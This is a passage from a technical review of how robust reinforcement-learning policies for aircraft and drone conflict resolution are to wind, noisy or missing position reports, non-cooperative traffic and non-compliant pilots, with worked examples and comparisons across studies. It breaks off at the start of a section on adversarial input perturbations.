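|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 50 to 100 m/s | 31 to 100 m/s |
| Acceleration | −0.5 to 0.5 m/s² | −0.8 to 0.5 m/s² |
| Turn rate | up to 3 degrees per second | up to 5 degrees per second |

The real aircraft should therefore be able to fly any path the policy produces in the simulator. But when the researchers connected the policy's output directly to the aircraft's controller, the mismatch in dynamics made control unreliable and caused oscillations. They solved this by having the system plan a whole path first. The policy and the simulator run together, each supplying the other's next input, and produce 19 waypoints spaced 20 seconds apart. A twentieth waypoint comes from the original route. Each waypoint has an arrival time, and the aircraft's ordinary controller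 corrects errors along the way.

This is sound engineering, but the network did not have to handle the new dynamics. While planning, it receives only the simulated responses it trained on, and the conventional controller handles the difference between those and the new aircraft's responses. Only the direct connection really tested whether the policy transfers to another aircraft's dynamics, and the policy did badly.

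In batch simulations with more than 10,000 random starting conditions, the system avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98% of the time. In most of the other cases, the aircraft started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable. Osipychev and colleagues consider the failure rate too high for the system to work alone, so they require a monitor that tracks the accumulated error and either requests a new path or switches to a backup. They left the flight data for a separate paper.

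None of the disturbances tested changed the intruder's behaviour. In both training and the batch test, the intruder keeps its course and doesn't react to the ownship. The planned path covers 400 seconds, which is a long time to rely on that assumption. An intruder at 75 m/s that turns by 30 degrees is 2.3 kilometres from its projected position a minute later, more than twice the required separation. A new plan takes less than 60 milliseconds to compute, so the system could respond quickly if the monitor detected the turn. But a monitor that only checks how well the ownship is following its waypoints would not detect it, because the ownship would still be following them.

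### Real weather and hidden plans

The tools for a better test of airliner control now exist. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of the airspace managed by the London Area Control Centre, which draws on records of more than 20 million flights. An automated controller can look up the forecast wind but not the wind that actually moves the aircraft, and both can come from real weather data. A simulated pilot carries out each instruction after a realistic delay and can be set to misunderstand it.

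Pepper and colleagues argue that without this randomness in the simulator, many learning methods implicitly learn the exact, noise-free paths they trained on and may then generalise poorly to real traffic. This argument applies directly to conflict resolvers. For a week of traffic in July 2019, they compared predicted and actual descents of Boeing 737-800s. The standard performance model was wrong by 1,009 feet per minute on average, and their improved model by 566. An error of 566 feet per minute lasting two minutes would put the aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height, which is more than the usual vertical separation minimum of 1,000 feet. They used a reconstruction of the actual wind, not a forecast, so forecast errors would add to this.

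The published trials on this simulator have not yet tested a learned policy. In January and August 2025, assessors rated a rule-based and an optimisation-based controller against the standard for trainee human controllers. The rule-based controller improved from unsatisfactory in all four competencies to satisfactory in three. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained policies on the same platform in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, but with at most two aircraft in an artificial sector. The same random process generated their training and test scenarios, so the policies were not tested outside their training distribution.

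Carvell and colleagues require aircraft to stay 5 miles apart even if the controller gives no further instructions, which would help with delay. They criticise earlier reward functions for penalising only actual losses of separation, because a policy can then put two aircraft on converging paths and rely on a later instruction to part them, which is dangerous if that instruction is delayed. Mallard, the planning system in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), applies the same idea without learning a policy. It simulates every aircraft's plan forwards, then repeats the simulation as if radio contact had been lost, and treats a loss of separation in either run as a conflict.

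The clearest experimental design for wind comes from research on keeping small quadrotors steady, a different task from separating aircraft. *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026) trains each policy at one of five levels of wind realism and tests it at all five. The levels include simple gusts, statistical turbulence and replayed output from a detailed airflow simulation. The 25 combinations are enough to calculate a shortfall for every wind, because each wind has one policy that trained in it and four that did not. A similar grid for conflict resolution could use calm air, uniform wind, wind that varies across the sector and recorded forecast errors.

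It could also include policies with and without a wind estimate as an input. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (2026) indicates how much an estimate might help. A policy that received one followed its path more accurately than a conventional controller in all 225 paired test flights. Its error was about 22% lower in a 4 m/s wind and 56% to 68% lower at 12 m/s. The researchers also ran the policy with its wind inputs set to zero to find out how much of this improvement came from sensing the wind.

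Researchers have studied hidden flight plans less. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026), a planner for avoiding other aircraft, assumes that intruders share their intended positions and times, directly or through a common service. It allows for errors in those positions, but not for a missing plan. Light aircraft flying by sight often provide no plan. *Reinforcement Learning for UAV Adaptive Conflict Detection and Resolution with VFR-dominated Aircraft* addresses this case by training a drone's policy against crewed aircraft that behave randomly.

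Random behaviour in training should at least stop a policy from relying on other aircraft flying straight. But real pilots turn for a reason, such as to join a circuit, follow a river or avoid a cloud, and several aircraft near the same airfield may all turn at the same place. Recorded tracks of light aircraft would be a good test of such a policy, because they contain these purposeful turns and the drone gets no warning of them.

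## Noisy, late and missing position reports

Wind and unannounced turns make an aircraft's future path uncertain. Its present position is also uncertain, because real position reports contain errors, arrive late and sometimes do not arrive. Most conflict resolvers, however, have trained on exact positions for every aircraft in range.

### Where the positions come from

Controllers rely mainly on secondary radar, which interrogates an aircraft's transponder and receives the aircraft's identity and altitude in reply. TCAS does the same between aircraft. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), TCAS interrogates an intruder every five seconds, or every second if the threat is higher, and calculates distance from the reply time. It estimates bearing from differences in the received signal, which is difficult and produces errors that persist from one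 reply to the next.

Many aircraft also broadcast their satellite-derived position through a system called ADS-B. TCAS still has to validate an ADS-B position with a transponder interrogation before using it to avoid a collision.

Small drones depend much more on broadcasts. They use Remote ID in the United States and ADS-L in European drone airspace. *Autonomous Separation in U-Space* (Rahman, Vlaskin and colleagues, 2024) describes ADS-L as one message per second containing the aircraft's state and an accuracy class, which ranges from better than 3 metres to worse than half a nautical mile. The position comes from the drone's own satellite receiver, and signals reflected by tall buildings can shift it by tens of metres (Zongo and Wei, 2026, *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*). Range limits and interference can also delay or block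 messages, so one drone may detect a conflict before the other does.

### A 600-metre encounter with bad data

The drone in the earlier example has an intruder 600 metres ahead and 40 metres to the side, closing at 20 m/s. In 30 seconds they will pass 40 metres apart, inside the 50-metre minimum.

An error of 1 m/s in the intruder's sideways velocity shifts the predicted miss distance by about 30 metres. If the true miss distance is 40 metres, the prediction can become 70 metres, which hides the conflict, or 10 metres, which leads to a larger manoeuvre than necessary. The same error can make an intruder that will pass safely at 70 metres look like a conflict at 40 metres.

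A system that has to derive velocity from successive positions can easily make a velocity error of that size. With one report per second and a random error of 10 metres in each, fitting a straight line to ten reports still leaves a typical velocity error of 1.1 m/s, and the aircraft move 180 metres closer together between the first report and the tenth.

A late position report makes an approaching intruder appear farther away than it is. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, a relative position that is 5 seconds old gives the drone a distance of 600 metres when the true distance is 500. If only the intruder's report is late, and each aircraft contributes half the closing speed, the error is 50 metres. A system that knows the age of the report can remove this error by projecting the intruder's position forwards, provided that the intruder has not turned.

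Random position errors make conflict detection probabilistic. Suppose each aircraft's reported position has a sideways error with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and its reported velocity is exact. The error in the distance between the two aircraft then has a standard deviation of about 14 metres, and a single pair of reports shows the conflict 76% of the time. If the errors are independent from one second to the next, the chance of missing the conflict five times in a row is less than 1 in 1,000. If a reflection from a building shifts all five reports by the same amount, that chance is 24%, the same as for a single pair.

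In their 2025 study of detection, Rahman and colleagues modelled errors in both position and velocity and found that the probability of detection is below 50% when the true time until loss of separation equals the look-ahead time. At that point, the estimated time is about as likely to be above the look-ahead time as below it, and some of the estimates below it fail the distance test. Detection becomes more likely as the aircraft approach each other, but the drone then has less time to manoeuvre.

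### Training with position noise and without it

Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty*, tested whether a policy needs to train on position errors to handle them. They trained two policies that set a drone's speed and heading, one with Gaussian noise on the observed positions and one without, and compared both with the hand-written Modified Voltage Potential rule.

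The two learned policies differed only slightly in losses of separation, and both consistently had fewer than the rule. Both tended to change speed and stay on course.

This design includes a policy trained for the noisy conditions, so it measures the shortfall directly. The shortfall was small, so the nominal policy was not brittle to this kind of error. The noise may still have raised the loss rates of both policies. Training with noise can also make learning harder, as it did in Bono and colleagues' experiments with video games, and this could have offset some of the benefit of noisy training.

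The rule is a strong baseline for encounters between two aircraft. In the 2024 study, Rahman and colleagues tested it against two velocity-obstacle rules, which calculate the set of velocities that would lead to a conflict and move the drone's velocity to the edge of that set. The positions had errors from the 30-metre accuracy class, the separation minimum was 50 metres and the look-ahead time was 15 seconds. They ran every whole-degree heading difference with four intruder speeds, 500 times each.

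The Modified Voltage Potential rule resolved 98.5% of conflicts, compared with 98.3% for the standard velocity-obstacle rule and 96.0% for a version of that rule with right-of-way priorities. But the standard velocity-obstacle rule resolved only 94% when the intruder flew at 15 knots and the headings were up to 45 degrees apart. The researchers suggest that the Modified Voltage Potential rule does better at such shallow angles because it makes slightly larger speed changes.

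When the two headings differed by 5 degrees, the sideways velocity that the Modified Voltage Potential rule selected averaged almost zero, with a standard deviation of 2.1 knots, so the position error determined whether the drone moved left or right. A new error a second later could reverse the direction, and the second manoeuvre would undo part of the first. The forward speed varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.55 knots. The learned policies may have done well by changing speed partly because a policy that keeps its course avoids these reversals.

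But speed changes cannot resolve every conflict. In the 600-metre encounter, the intruder flies parallel to the drone's path in the opposite direction, so it will pass 40 metres away even if the drone slows to a hover. Preferring speed changes works best where most conflicts are between crossing paths, so the advantage over the rule may depend on the mix of encounter angles.

It also depends on the task. In *Centralized Landing Flow Merging for Drones Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vlaskin, Groot and colleagues, 2026), a learned controller with complete knowledge of ten landing drones was less safe than the same rule because of a few outlier scenarios.

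Gaussian noise simulates noisy reports but not late or missing ones, since every aircraft still appears in the data, close to its true position. Fremond and colleagues also expose their centralised resolver to lost messages.

### How large the noise is compared with the margin

An earlier test covered a wider range of noise. *Self-organized free-flight arrival for urban air mobility* (Waltz, Okhrin and Schultz, 2024) describes a policy trained using exact positions to guide aircraft around a landing site and bring them in one at a time. The aircraft fly within 800 metres of the site at 10 to 16 m/s and cannot hover. The policy can turn each one by up to 5 degrees per second. An incident is recorded when two aircraft come within 100 metres of each other, and an accident when they come within 10 metres.

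Waltz and colleagues then added random errors to every position, with standard deviations of 10, 20 and 100 metres, and ran the policy with up to 30 aircraft. Safety and efficiency held up at 10 and 20 metres. At 100 metres, incidents became more frequent and accidents occurred. The researchers consider the 100-metre level extreme and of limited practical relevance.

They attribute the good results mainly to the network's memory. Its recurrent layers process the current observation and the two before it, so the policy can average out some of the noise. However, they did not test a version without memory, and averaging three independent reports can only reduce a 20-metre error to about 12 metres at best. The policy also kept aircraft far apart, which probably helped. In a trial with 12 aircraft and no noise, no two aircraft came within 300 metres of each other, so a 20-metre error would have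 used up little of the margin.

The reward encouraged this spacing by penalising aircraft for being near each other before they were within 100 metres. The penalty was about 1 at 300 metres and about 5 just outside 100 metres. Groot and colleagues' layered-airspace drones were penalised only once separation was lost, which gives a policy trained on exact data no direct incentive to leave a margin. A penalty that starts early may therefore be a simple defence against position errors, although the wider spacing takes up more airspace.

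The next table compares the errors in four studies with the separation the aircraft had to keep. Some figures are maximum errors, and others describe a typical spread.

| Study | Position error | Required distance | Error as a share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badea and colleagues | Up to 500 m | 5 NM | 5% |
| Waltz and colleagues | Standard deviation of 10, 20 or 100 m | 100 m | 10%, 20% or 100% |
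| Rahman and colleagues, 2024 | 30 m accuracy class | 50 m | 60% |
| Zongo and Wei | Up to 60 m in each coordinate | 100 m | 60% |

"Robust to position noise" can therefore mean different things depending on the required separation. An error of 20 metres is a fifth of the 100 metres Waltz and colleagues required, but it would be two-fifths of a 50-metre drone minimum.

Their noise was also easier to handle than real errors in two ways. It was independent from one second to the next, so a policy with even a short memory could average it out, whereas the error caused by a signal reflecting off a building may last as long as the aircraft is near that building. It also affected only positions and left out velocity errors, which are so damaging over 30 seconds. The researchers later flew the policy on five miniature drones, but a camera system measured the drones' positions, so the flights did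 not test satellite positioning errors.

### Filtering the reports first

Existing collision avoidance systems do not act on raw reports. They first combine them into a track, usually with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts where the aircraft should be now, compares the prediction with the new report, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the report. For one coordinate,

$$\hat{x} = x_{pred} + K\,(z - x_{pred}), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P + \sigma^2}$$

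where $z$ is the report, $\sigma$ is its typical error and $P$ is the variance of the prediction. If the prediction is good to 5 metres and the report to 10, then $K$ is 25 / 125 = 0.2. A report that differs from the prediction by 30 metres moves the estimate by only 6.

When a report is missing, the filter keeps predicting the aircraft's position and $P$ grows, so the filter gives the next report more weight. A gap in the reports of a known aircraft therefore causes a position error of roughly known size. But if an aircraft flying at 10 m/s turns by 30 degrees at the start of a five-second gap, it ends up 26 metres from its predicted position. If the reports have a persistent error, the filter settles on the wrong position while $P$ shrinks as if the estimate were improving.

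A filter can also introduce a distribution shift, because its estimates lag behind a turning aircraft and a policy trained on exact positions has never received lagged ones. Training the policy on the filter's estimates would let it learn to allow for the lag.

### Telling the policy how good the data are

A policy that receives only positions has to use the same margin whether the reports are accurate or not. If it also received the accuracy class from each ADS-L message, it could keep a larger distance from aircraft with less accurate reports. Pham and colleagues included an uncertainty level in the inputs to the policy they trained for uncertain manoeuvres.

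Katz and colleagues explain that TCAS decides from a single estimate of each intruder's state, while ACAS X, its intended successor, uses a set of weighted samples. In an invented example, the best estimate of the miss distance is 70 metres, but there is a 25% chance that it is really 40, which would be a loss of separation. A system that uses only the best estimate does nothing. If the penalty is 100 for a loss of separation and 1 for a small manoeuvre, waiting has an expected penalty of 25, so a system that uses the samples manoeuvres.

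For late reports, the corresponding input is the age of the data. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulator in which a drone receives the distance, bearing and age of each nearby track. Every episode has its own refresh period. Between refreshes the old values stay in place while their age increases, and sometimes the simulator blanks the tracks altogether. A recurrent network retains information from earlier observations, so it can still respond to an intruder whose track has gone blank. The experiments test what happens when a pilot or safety system temporarily takes over from the policy, so they do not measure how much the age input helps by itself.

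Another approach allows for the error without retraining the network. Zongo and Wei took a speed-control policy trained on clean data and adjusted the reported positions and speeds it received so that each pair of drones appeared closer together and closing faster. In simulated traffic of about 65 drones per episode, this reduced the average number of NMACs, counted as approaches within 100 metres, from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode across different levels of error. Leaving the data uncorrected and instead overriding actions that failed a separate safety check made almost no difference.

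The position errors were worst-case errors chosen to hide danger, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to random noise. With no error, the correction raised the NMAC rate from 0.02 to 0.08. This increase is uncertain because it is only a change from 2 to 8 in 100 episodes. It is plausible, though, because a policy that treats aircraft at a safe distance as close may well slow its aircraft unnecessarily and disturb the traffic behind it.

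The correction could also cause a policy that changes heading to turn a drone towards an intruder. At the setting Zongo and Wei recommend, it moves the apparent positions of two drones up to 84 metres closer together along each map axis. In the 600-metre encounter, with one axis along the flight path, an intruder 40 metres to the left would appear 44 metres to the right. Turning left to avoid it would take the drone towards the real intruder. The policy in their experiment only changes speed, so this error could not occur there. In other policies, stopping the shift when the apparent separation along an axis reaches zero would prevent it.

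### A missing aircraft

None of these corrections works for an aircraft that has never appeared in the data. The policy can allow for a 30-metre position error by keeping a larger distance from the aircraft, but it needs a reported position to do so. A missing aircraft also has no accuracy class or report age that could lead the policy to increase that distance.

Suppose a drone's attention mechanism gives a weight of 0.9 to an intruder on a collision course and 0.1 to a harmless one. If the dangerous intruder's report is lost, the harmless one's weight rises to 1, because the weights always add up to 1. The network's output is then the same as if the harmless aircraft were the only one nearby. Adding noise during training cannot correct this, because the noisy data still contain an entry for every aircraft.

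Training with lost reports can help if the intruder has reported before. The policy then has a history to use, and its input can include a flag that distinguishes a lost track from an absence of traffic. Conrad and colleagues also calculate the reward from the true positions even when the policy's data are missing, so the policy is still penalised for approaching an intruder whose track is lost. If the intruder has never reported, this penalty can only teach general caution, such as avoiding places where traffic often appears without warning.

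Detecting such an intruder requires another sensor. Katz and colleagues mention airborne radar and cameras for detecting gliders and ultralights, which may not carry transponders, and ACAS X can use data from both. These sensors have limited range and also miss some aircraft, so a test of the policy should include late first detections as well as noisy tracks.

A lost message can also affect only one of two drones. If the first drone misses the second's reports but the second receives the first's, the second can still manoeuvre. However, it may have learned to make only half of the manoeuvre and leave the rest to the first, which will hold its course as a non-cooperative aircraft would.

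## Aircraft that do not cooperate or comply

A policy trained only with copies of itself can come to rely on the other aircraft to make half of every manoeuvre. Both aircraft act to resolve each conflict in training, so a policy that could resolve it alone receives the same reward as one that can manage only its half.

### Half a manoeuvre each

In the 600-metre encounter, two drones are on course to pass 40 metres apart in 30 seconds, which is less than the 50-metre minimum. If each moves 5 metres away from the other's path, they pass at exactly 50 metres, but if only one moves, they pass at 45.

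A policy decides again every few seconds, so it has a chance to make up the difference. Suppose it decides every 12 seconds, as in Brittain and Wei's system, and each time covers half of the clearance still missing. It gains 5 metres from its first decision, 2.5 from the second with 18 seconds left, and 1.25 from the third with 6 seconds left. The drones pass 48.75 metres apart, which is still a loss of separation. Gaining the same clearance in less time takes more speed, so the drone ends up moving sideways at 0.51 m/s, although 0.33 m/s from the start would have been enough.

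If the policy made a decision every second, the missing clearance would be almost zero. Relying on the other aircraft is therefore mostly harmless when there is plenty of time and the policy decides often. But if the intruder appears only three seconds away, even a policy that decides every second can make only three decisions, and the result is again 48.75 metres.

A learned policy could do worse than this simple rule. In training, whenever the ownship had completed its half of a manoeuvre, the intruder had completed the other half, so training included no observations in which only the ownship had manoeuvred. Given such an observation, the network may treat it as a new conflict and keep manoeuvring, or it may straighten out as it did in training. Training does not determine which it will do.

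Training against intruders that never react removes this dependence, but it doesn't teach aircraft to coordinate. Osipychev and colleagues trained their policy this way, so it had to make the whole manoeuvre itself, and training did not reward a convention for sharing it. If two aircraft using such a policy meet head-on and each picks left or right at random, half the time they are still in each other's way.

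A compromise is to make the intruders partly unreliable. In 2019 work on dense airspace, Li and colleagues trained the correction network against intruders that followed the table-based avoidance rule with some randomness. The rule scores each action, and the simulator converted the scores into probabilities. An intruder choosing between two actions whose scores differ by 1 takes the better one 73% of the time. Few intruders would have made the wrong choice throughout an encounter, though, because each decision was a new random draw.

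### Unseen, unresponsive, unpredictable or disobedient

Studies use "non-cooperative" for several kinds of aircraft. The table shows the 600-metre encounter with each kind. The ownship makes its usual 5-metre contribution if it has data on the intruder, and makes no later correction.

| Behaviour of the other aircraft | What the policy receives | Distance at closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen, holds its course | Nothing | 40 m |
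| Seen, but does not react | Accurate position and velocity | 45 m |
| Seen, then turns two degrees towards the ownship | Accurate data, but the projection is now wrong | about 35 m |
| Ignores an instruction to move 5 m away | Accurate data, possibly with the instruction | 45 m |
| Moves 5 m the wrong way | Accurate data, possibly with the instruction | 40 m |

Of the aircraft that do not cooperate or comply, one that is visible and never reacts should be the easiest to avoid, because the constant-velocity projection is exact for it, but not for a cooperative aircraft that is about to manoeuvre. A policy that fails to avoid it has learned to rely on the other aircraft to help resolve the conflict. When an intruder turns without warning, even a policy that always makes the whole avoidance manoeuvre itself can fail, and it needs either a larger margin or time to respond.

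An ignored instruction can also make the policy's input misleading. In the New York air-taxi system, Brittain and colleagues included every intruder's previous action in the network's input. If an intruder was told to slow down but its pilot did not, the network receives the "slow down" action together with an unchanged speed. This combination would rarely occur in training with aircraft that follow instructions, so including the previous action could make the policy's response worse than if it had only the speed.

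### Partners that follow another rule

Two aircraft can both try to avoid each other and still work together badly. Bilgin, Verdoucq and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Interoperability of Deconfliction Algorithms in UAS Traffic Management* with two hand-written methods. Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA) finds the smallest change in relative velocity that avoids a conflict and assigns half of it to each aircraft, so it depends on the other aircraft making its half of the change. Potential Guidance Flow (PGFlow) treats each aircraft as a source in a moving fluid, and the flow carries other aircraft around it, always to the right.

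Small drones with perfect information about one another crossed a two-dimensional circle in 1,000 runs for each combination. The table gives the risk ratio, which is the rate of NMACs (here, approaches within 15 metres) divided by the rate with no avoidance.

| Drones | ORCA only | PGFlow only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

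The last column, for mixed traffic, is higher than the other two in every row. It should lie between them if mixing did no harm, which suggests that mixing itself makes results worse. Mixed traffic still avoided 77% to 84% of the NMACs, and Bilgin and colleagues describe it as comparable to traffic with a single method and consider mixing feasible. Their simulator also includes a non-cooperative vehicle that can fly straight or under human control, but they left it out of these tests to keep the runs repeatable.

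Learned policies can adapt to a different partner if they train with it. In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, two companies each fly ten drones along routes near Dallas that merge and then cross. Each company's drones follow its own policy, which can change only their speed. The table gives NMACs per episode, counted as approaches within 100 metres. In the middle column, one company's drones are faster and have longer-range sensors.

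| Policies of the two fleets | Different drones | Identical drones |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based and rule-based | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Learned and learned | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Learned and rule-based | 0.006 | 0.14 |

A learned policy did best when paired with a rule-based policy, even though the two were quite different. The rule-based policy stayed fixed while the learned one trained with it, whereas two learning policies each had to adapt to a partner that kept changing. It may therefore be more important for a training partner to be predictable than to be similar.

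However, every policy was tested with the same partner it had trained with, so the experiment does not show what happens with an unfamiliar partner. The researchers could have tested this without further training. They repeated the training with five random starts, so pairing one company's policy from each run with the other company's policy from each of the other four runs would have given 20 unfamiliar pairs.

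When the two learned fleets flew different drones, about three-quarters of the remaining NMACs involved one drone from each company. The route layout brings the companies together, since both merges join a route of one company to a route of the other, and half the possible pairs of crossing routes at the intersection also involve both companies. This share is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the two policies coordinate poorly.

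### Traffic without any avoidance

Brittain and colleagues also tested their air-taxi policy among aircraft with no separation policy. They simulated a fleet of 100 over New York and left a random share of it unequipped. The unequipped aircraft kept their planned speeds and altitudes. Every four seconds, the equipped aircraft could change speed or move between five stacked lanes. With at least 95% of the fleet equipped, the risk ratio was 0.05. With 75% or less equipped, the air-taxi policy did worse than D2MAV-A, the older attention-based policy that Guo and colleagues tested in new sectors. In this comparison, D2MAV-A could also change altitude.

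The new policy was trained on 2.36 billion steps of experience and the older one on 256 million. Longer training with cooperative aircraft may have made the new policy more dependent on them, but the training algorithms also differ, so this is only a possibility. Brittain and colleagues describe the test as a sweep run after training, but they also write that the algorithms "must learn and adapt to the non-cooperative aircraft", so it is unclear whether either policy had encountered unequipped traffic during training.

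Some of the extra risk is unavoidable. If each aircraft is equipped at random, the share of pairs in which neither aircraft can react falls quickly as equipage rises:

| Share of aircraft equipped | Neither in a pair equipped | One equipped | Both equipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| 95% | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90% |

No policy can prevent an NMAC between two unequipped aircraft, so with half the fleet equipped, even a perfect policy would have a risk ratio of about 0.25. The new policy's risk ratio was roughly 0.35, up from 0.05 in a fully equipped fleet, and most of that increase comes from pairs it could not influence. The remaining 0.10 above the perfect policy's ratio comes from the other three-quarters of pairs, which means that about 13% of their NMACs still occurred. This is worse than the 5% in a fully equipped fleet, but the policy still prevented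 most of the NMACs it could influence.

In a separate test, every aircraft ran the policy, but a random share of them received no data on any intruder for the whole flight. With half the fleet affected, the older policy's risk ratio was about 0.7, at least twice its value with half the fleet unequipped. Unequipped aircraft fly a steady path, but an aircraft running the policy without data on other traffic may still change speed or altitude, so its neighbours have to avoid an unpredictable aircraft that is unaware of them. The new policy did much better than the older one in this test, and its lead grew as more aircraft lost their data. It had done worse than the older policy when a quarter to a half of the fleet was unequipped, so a designer would choose a different policy depending on which test they used.

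### A drone service trained with faults

Fremond and colleagues (2026) studied how to train a resolver for traffic that it only partly controls. Like their earlier solver, it runs on the ground and applies one shared policy to drones and air taxis, but it uses a transformer network. The surrounding traffic includes non-cooperative drones and air taxis and, in some simulations, airliners and light aircraft.

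Fremond and colleagues trained a baseline version of their agent in ideal conditions and other versions with noisy positions, lost communication and sensor defects. The most resilient version had trained with several kinds of fault. In non-cooperative traffic, it had a third as many critical safety violations as the baseline. It was also resilient when cooperative and non-cooperative aircraft were mixed, as long as the non-cooperative ones did not change their intent.

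Both versions faced the same kind of traffic, so the comparison indicates that different training could have prevented an estimated two-thirds or more of the baseline's violations. The ratio does not show how much risk remains, because a threefold reduction could be a fall from 9 violations per 1,000 flights to 3, or from 0.09 to 0.03.

Training on faulty data probably helped with uncooperative traffic because the faults included lost communication. A drone that does not receive its instruction flies on as before, so to nearby aircraft it is the same as an intruder that does not react. A policy that learned to make only half of each manoeuvre and leave the rest to the other aircraft would have lost reward in those episodes. Noisy positions could also have helped by encouraging wider margins.

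The best version was still modestly vulnerable when all the traffic was non-cooperative and changed its intent during flight, and unfamiliarity could again explain this. A drone that has lost contact normally keeps to its plan, so training with lost messages gives little practice with intruders that change theirs. But such traffic is also harder for any policy, because no other aircraft helps resolve the conflict and projections soon become outdated. Training another version on intruders that change intent would show how much of the weakness comes from unfamiliarity.

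The simulations with crewed aircraft showed a problem that training alone may not solve. Fremond and colleagues conclude that combining drones with airliners and light aircraft under the existing airspace classes remains hazardous when the ground service has a short look-ahead and too little time to react. In a hypothetical example, a light aircraft flies directly towards a drone that must stay 600 metres from it. At 15 m/s, the drone needs 40 seconds to move 600 metres sideways. A 20-second look-ahead lets it move 300 metres at most, and less once the service has detected the conflict and sent the instruction. Even the best possible policy would fail here, so the agent's performance would drop without falling short of what is achievable. A longer look-ahead would help, but the service would then depend more on predicting where the pilot will go.

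### Whether robustness carries over

Lost messages may have prepared Fremond and colleagues' policy for unresponsive traffic because the two disturbances had similar effects. A much larger study outside aviation suggests that designers should not count on robustness to one disturbance carrying over to another. For *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments on teams of learning agents. The 18 tasks cover robot hands, quadrotor swarms, traffic signals and voltage control in power grids.

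They trained the teams in undisturbed conditions, changing one design setting at a time to produce 34 versions for each task, with five random starts each. They then tested all the teams without a disturbance and with 13 disturbances. Six altered the agents' observations, six altered their actions, and one varied physical properties such as mass. For the action disturbances, they blended another policy into the agents' own, giving it a weight of 10% if the disturbance affected the whole team or 20% if it affected a single agent.

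Li and colleagues calculated how well a team's performance under one disturbance predicted its performance under another. Correlations were much weaker between categories of disturbance (observation, action and environment) than within them. They also differed significantly depending on whether the disturbances affected one agent or all of them. The researchers conclude that robustness does not generalise across types of disturbance or numbers of affected agents.

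Their test shows that these relationships are weaker, but not that they are absent. It also compares teams trained without disturbances, so it measures which teams happened to be robust, not how far deliberate robust training carries over. On that question, Li and colleagues cite two earlier training methods. One made agents robust to disturbed actions but left them vulnerable to disturbed observations. The other prepared teams for small disturbances to every agent, but those teams failed when a large disturbance affected only one agent. The second failure most closely resembles a sector with one non-cooperative aircraft.

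A team's undisturbed score was a useful guide to its performance only under mild disturbances, and it became less predictive as disturbances did more damage. An operator who picks the policy with the fewest losses of separation in fully cooperative traffic may therefore not get the one that copes best with an aircraft outside the system.

Sharing one network among the agents lowered average performance, both with and without disturbances. Li and colleagues suggest that a shared policy relies on the other agents following it too, which makes it more vulnerable when those agents are disturbed. This supports the concern about half-manoeuvres only indirectly, because many of the tasks required agents to play different roles. Sharing helped when the agents were identical. A fleet of identical drones is closer to that case, so varying the other traffic in training is probably a better remedy than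 giving each drone its own network.

MADDPG withstood action disturbances better than the other two training algorithms, which are related to PPO. Li and colleagues attribute this to the random noise MADDPG adds to actions throughout training, while the other two gradually settle on nearly fixed choices. In air traffic, such noise would also make each aircraft's neighbours slightly unreliable until the end of training.

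### Pilots who ignore or reverse an instruction

Hardly any published tests of learned resolvers include non-compliant pilots. The aircraft in Badea and colleagues' delay test always complied, though up to three seconds late, and Brittain and colleagues' unequipped aircraft received no instructions. Pepper and colleagues' simulated pilots can misunderstand instructions, but the trials with assessors did not use a learned policy. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) lists handling aircraft without transponders as a competency outside its scope, because the simulator represents these aircraft as if they had transponders.

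A safety argument can also assume that pilots comply. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) analyses VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system whose neural networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. When the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the model assumes that the pilot accelerates towards that rate at between a quarter and a third of the acceleration due to gravity. Over 20 seconds from level flight, the slowest pilot to respond gains about 460 feet and the quickest about 470. The analysis does not cover a pilot who ignores the advice and gains no height, or one who descends at 1,500 feet per minute instead and ends up more than 900 feet below the expected height.

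A test of non-compliance needs to specify how missed instructions are distributed among pilots. Suppose that pilots ignore 10% of instructions at random and the policy repeats an instruction every 12 seconds. The chance that a given pilot misses three in a row is 1 in 1,000. If instead one pilot in ten is on the wrong radio frequency and misses every instruction, the overall rate is still 10%, but the chance of missing three in a row rises to 1 in 10. Li and colleagues' results suggest testing these two cases separately, since a policy that handles occasional lapses by all pilots may fail when one aircraft never responds.

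The policy also needs to detect when an aircraft has not complied, which is much easier with airliners than with small drones. An airliner that turns by 22.5 degrees at 450 knots moves almost 900 metres sideways in 10 seconds, so a missing turn is soon visible in the position reports. In the 600-metre encounter, a compliant drone moves only 5 metres aside over 30 seconds. With a position error of 10 metres, a single report cannot show whether it has moved, and by the time enough reports have accumulated, the other drone may have little time left to make the rest of the manoeuvre. Larger and earlier manoeuvres would make non-compliance easier to detect, but they would take up more airspace.

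## Adversarial changes to one aircraft's inputs

Unlike wind, noisy reports and unresponsive pilots, adversarial perturbations are chosen to exploit a policy's weaknesses. Researchers simulate them to measure how badly a policy can act when its inputs differ only slightly from ones it handles well.

### How the gradient finds a harmful change

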